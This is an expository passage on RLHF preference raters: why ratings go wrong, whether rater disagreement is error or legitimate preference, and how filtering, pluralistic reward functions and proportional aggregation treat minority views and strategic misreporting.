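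No published study appears to have found paid raters misreporting to steer a model. This is weak evidence that they don't, because hardly anyone has looked, and a false preference looks the same as a sincere but unusual one. But paid raters seldom have a stake in the finished model, and they have reasons to save time. Low effort and chatbot use are better supported explanations for their bad ratings than deliberate manipulation. Strategic misreporting is more plausible among organisations that share a model and among volunteers who care which model wins.

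### Data that would separate the explanations

To distinguish these causes, a developer would need to observe the same people under different conditions. Each cause should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Same pair several weeks later | Pair with an obvious answer | Higher pay for careful work | Ratings no longer affect the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Answer often changes | Often wrong | Quality improves | No improvement |
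| Copying a chatbot | Answer usually matches the chatbot's | Usually right | Copying falls if checks can detect it | No improvement |
| No settled opinion | Answer often changes | Usually right | Little change | No improvement |
| Steering the model | Answer stays the same | Wrong when that helps the rater's aim | Little change unless pay outweighs the aim | Lying stops |
| Honest disagreement | Answer stays the same | Usually right | Little change | No change |

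The last column requires an experiment in which raters have a stake in the result. A developer could recruit people who will use the finished model and tell them truthfully which batches of ratings will train it and which are only for research. If careful work paid the same in both and the same people gave more extreme answers in the training batches, they would probably be answering strategically. They might also take more care when their answers matter, so both kinds of batch would need some pairs with known answers to measure this.

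The developer should also vary pay at random. If only the best raters receive higher pay, the developer can't tell whether pay improved their work. To study chatbot use, the developer could have some raters work under supervision, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues did with their in-person group, and compare their choices with those of raters working at home.

Detecting unclear instructions requires a separate test. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) attributes disagreement to the material, the task and the raters, and notes that these can interact. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters would give the same answers weeks later, so repeating items would make their disagreement look like an honest difference in values. The developer could define the word more precisely for a random half of the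 raters. If those raters then disagreed less, the unclear instructions had caused at least part of the disagreement.

Most public preference datasets can't support such comparisons because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Companies with thousands of contractors could collect the missing data during ordinary work by repeating a small share of pairs and recording who rated them, when, and on what terms.

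## Whether disagreement among raters is an error or a legitimate preference

When two careful, honest raters choose different responses, whether one of them is wrong depends on their job. Coyne distinguishes three jobs. Raters may apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide, in which case a rater who departs from what the developer would have said has made a mistake. They may instead provide evidence, either about the world (is this dose of medicine safe?) or about a community (do most people here find this word offensive?). Or they may have some authority over the result, like members of a small legislature. Their choice then counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

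Each role permits different remedies for bad ratings. The first two columns of the table follow Coyne, and the others apply the same reasoning to the remedies.

| Raters' role | Whom to choose | Remedies that fit | Remedies that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Gold questions with the developer's answers, removing raters who diverge | Giving dissenters a share of the result |
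| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Weighting by past accuracy, peer prediction | Keeping known errors for the sake of variety |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Checks on effort, recording the full split | Removing outliers, paying for agreement |
| Authority over the result | A random, representative sample | Checks on effort, voting rules that resist exaggeration | Removing outliers, overruling raters with the developer's answers |

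Penalising raters who deviate from the majority makes sense when they supply evidence about a fact. If 70 of 100 pharmacists call a dose safe and their errors are unrelated, the other 30 are probably wrong. But the majority view is only a proxy for the truth. Coyne notes that people exposed to a harm can often recognise it when outsiders can't, so the 30 may know something the others have missed.

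Under the authority reading, the same penalty takes influence away from people who are entitled to it whether or not they are right. But few hired raters have that entitlement. Coyne argues that a group gains authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its choices. A developer who removes dissenters from an ordinary pool of contractors may do nothing wrong, but can't then say that the model reflects what the public wants.

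Developers have treated raters differently. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. In 2022, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few for very poor work. Coyne reads the first approach as using raters to extend the developer's own judgment, and the second as treating raters' judgments as evidence. Instructions often leave the raters' role unclear. For example, OpenAI told raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless but did not say by whose standard, so some may have applied company policy and others their own values.

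Coyne recommends different procedures for different kinds of questions. The developer can decide the model's tone, knowledgeable raters can judge medical accuracy, and a representative sample can show what a community finds offensive. Whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer should be decided by raters with authority, because declining raises questions of democratic legitimacy even though it is clear who won. Coyne doesn't say how much each procedure should count when they conflict, so the developer still has to decide that.

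### How a cut-off removes a minority

Suppose 100 honest raters judge a set of pairs, and on every pair the same 70 prefer one answer and the same 30 prefer the other. Each rater in the majority agrees with 69 of the other 99 raters (70 per cent), while each rater in the minority agrees with 29 (29 per cent). A developer who removes every rater whose agreement rate is below 50 per cent therefore removes exactly the 30 raters in the minority.

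The data now look excellent because average agreement between raters has risen from 58 to 100 per cent, although no rater was careless to begin with. Before the cut-off, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards was 0.85. Afterwards, no finite gap is large enough, because the Bradley–Terry formula never gives a probability of exactly 100 per cent, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart until something else stops it.

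The cut-off removes dissenters only because the same people dissent each time. If every pair split the raters 70–30 but a different 30 per cent dissented at random, everyone would agree with the others about 58 per cent of the time and stay in the pool. The rule therefore excludes people who consistently differ from the majority. A rater who always gave the most common answer without reading anything would agree with 70 per cent of the honest raters and pass.

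*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) shows the same weakness in real data. Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still included raters whom earlier researchers had identified as spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated chatbot safety were spammers. The other included 40 spammers among 207 Mechanical Turk workers who answered questions about their jobs. Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with three standard measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores.

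The filters worked best when they removed very few people. On the safety ratings, two of the measures classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone did, but only while they removed less than 10 per cent. On the workers' survey, no measure beat keeping everyone. Beyond about 5 per cent, the filters tended to remove honest dissenters and move the average answers away from those of the honest raters. Most spammers were indistinguishable from honest raters, and those who did stand out gave nearly the same answer every time. Filters that look for erratic answers miss these spammers. The labels identifying spammers may contain mistakes, since they came from the earlier researchers' checks.

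### Keeping several reward functions

A developer who wants to preserve a 70–30 split can train several reward functions instead of one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For a pair of responses, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score it higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

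average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. In the example, two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have an error of zero. A single function has to side with one group, and its error is at least 0.3², or 0.09.

The main theorem states that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many raters or prompts there are. In a simple version of the argument, k raters are drawn at random, and each one's preferences serve as a reward function with weight 1/k. The average squared error from sampling is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw must have an error that small. With 25 functions, the squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

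The theorem doesn't give the developer a way to find the set, since nobody observes a rater's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with all the vote shares known. They instead use an approximate method that fits one reward model to the vote shares, fits each later one to the remaining error, and readjusts all the weights after each addition.

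They tested this on four datasets, using up to eight reward models built from Llama-3-8B. On prompts held out from training, two to four models were often enough to beat the lowest error that any single function could achieve by always siding with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models. The models also ranked new responses differently, so they weren't copies of one another.

The comparison puts an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model at a disadvantage. Such a model can also predict that 70 per cent of raters will prefer A, but Halpern and colleagues count each reward function as one vote for whichever response it scores higher, which discards that percentage. This is reasonable if later training pushes the language model hard towards the higher score. However, they did not fine-tune language models on the separate rewards, and in one of the four datasets the "raters" were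 themselves reward models.

A developer with several rewards can train a separate language model on each, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the rewards' weights. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these for highly contested subjects.

The method doesn't need to know who gave which rating, but without that information it can't distinguish between populations that produce identical vote shares. Suppose half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of raters in the second.

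Halpern and colleagues also propose removing reward functions that disagree with raters far more often than the best single function does, but this can exclude the minority again. In the 70–30 example, the majority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 30 per cent of the time and the minority's function 70 per cent. A cutoff of twice the best function's rate would remove the minority's function, but a cutoff of three times would keep it.

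### What separate rewards do to the gain from lying

Halpern and colleagues treat ratings as honest and don't analyse misreporting. With only two responses, a rater gains nothing by lying, whether the model is trained with a single reward or separate ones, but the choice affects how much a vote matters. If the model has separate rewards and picks answers according to their weights, one rater in 100 moves the result by one percentage point. If a single reward always selects the winner, one vote usually changes nothing but can decide the outcome when the two responses are nearly tied.

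With three or more responses, raters can gain by lying even when the result is roughly proportional. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that finds each response's lowest share of votes in any two-way comparison and produces responses in proportion to those shares. The lowest share is an upper limit on the share of raters who rank that response first, because those raters would choose it in every comparison.

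Suppose 30 per cent of raters rank the responses A, C, B, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 30 per cent rank them C, A, B. The worst head-to-head results are 30 per cent for A, 40 for B and 60 for C. The model produces responses in proportion to these results, so it produces A 23 per cent of the time. If the first group pretends to prefer B to C, C's worst result drops to 30 per cent and A's share rises to 30 per cent. B's share also rises, from 31 to 40 per cent, so the lie helps the group only if it cares mainly about A. If the group places no value on B, it benefits only if it values C less than about 43 per cent as much as A.

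Kim and colleagues proved that, under their rule, a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by lying. They don't claim that the rule is strategyproof. For a group of 30 per cent, the limit is 65 per cent, so the worst case still allows a large distortion. The average distortion was much smaller in a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, where a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and by 0.09 points under a version of their rule. Proportionality made the recommendations less popular overall. The most proportional version's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 60 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for RLHF. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model but did not test manipulation on it.

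Choosing a small number of reward functions also resembles electing a committee, where proportional rules can reward free-riding. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with five voters and three seats. Three voters approve of candidates a, b and c, and two approve of a, b and d. Each voter adds 1 point to a committee's score for the first member they approve of, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third, and the committee with the highest score wins. Honest votes elect a, b and c. If one of the last two voters reports approving only of d, the winners are a, b and d. That voter then gets all three of their favourites, because the other voters' support is enough to elect a and b.

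Peters proved that no rule for electing committees of three or more can combine even weak forms of proportionality and strategyproofness. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, found the same conflict when voters approve parties that can hold several seats, a setting closer to reward functions with unequal weights. They showed that a proportional rule can still prevent voters who approve of none of the elected parties from gaining by lying. These theorems concern approval votes instead of pairwise comparisons, so they don't establish whether the conflict extends to reward functions, but they give little reason to expect that proportional rewards will make honest reporting each rater's best strategy.

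### The case for filtering

Developers who filter can reply that a 70–30 split doesn't show that 30 per cent of people hold the minority view. If 40 raters sincerely prefer A and 60 flip coins, the result is also 70–30. A calibrated set of rewards would then give a weight of 0.3 to a preference that nobody has. A person who controls 30 of 100 accounts would likewise get 30 per cent of the result. A majority vote would select A in both cases, so discarding the minority helps when the minority is noise or fraud. As Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some conscientious raters also have no settled view to preserve.

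Error is harder to distinguish from legitimate preference when each item has only a few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three raters each, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean one rater misread the post. Three raters who hold the same opinion but independently give the wrong label 10 per cent of the time will still split 2–1 on 27 per cent of posts.

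### Telling dissent from noise

Repeated items can separate the 30 honest dissenters from coin-flippers, but not from manipulators who lie consistently.

Asking raters to explain their disagreements can help separate errors from legitimate preferences. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, raters reviewed the cases where they had disagreed. They had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and raters usually accepted that the other person's reading was valid. The original differences were therefore a mix of errors and valid readings, and a developer who treated them all as conflicts of values would have greatly overestimated the conflict.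 Asking for explanations takes extra time, and a dishonest rater can invent a reason for an answer.

Group patterns can show whether dissent is systematic. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate right answer for each group of raters, such as an age group, and treats raters as unreliable only when they depart from their own group's answer. It was tested on 150 simulated raters, split 80–20 between two groups, with five labels per item. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes one right answer for everyone. Raising the share of spam from 0 to 25 per cent lowered accuracy on the minority's opinions by about 4 per cent on average.

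The simulation suited the method because all honest members of a group shared the same opinion. Real groups are less uniform, and a rater who disagrees with both the majority and their own group would still look like a spammer. The developer also has to know which groups matter. If the 30 dissenters in the example were spread evenly across every recorded group, the method would misclassify them as noise.

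The timing of disagreement can also help distinguish error from legitimate preference. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes raters who labelled political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Throughout the project, they often disagreed over whether a passage was negative or neutral, which fits the language's use of indirect criticism. In later batches, disagreement rose across all pairs of labels at once. The study attributes this rise to raters working mechanically and at different times, and recommends correcting those problems without trying to eliminate the stable disagreement.

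Keeping dissenters in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will represent them well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models designed to predict each rater's answers and found that they predicted raters who agreed with others better than those who didn't. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough.

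Any of these tests can misjudge someone, so it helps if a developer can reverse the decision. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each rater's labels separately and suggests courts as a model, since they issue one binding ruling by majority vote but keep the dissenting opinions on record. A developer could likewise train on a filtered set but keep the removed labels and the reason for each removal.
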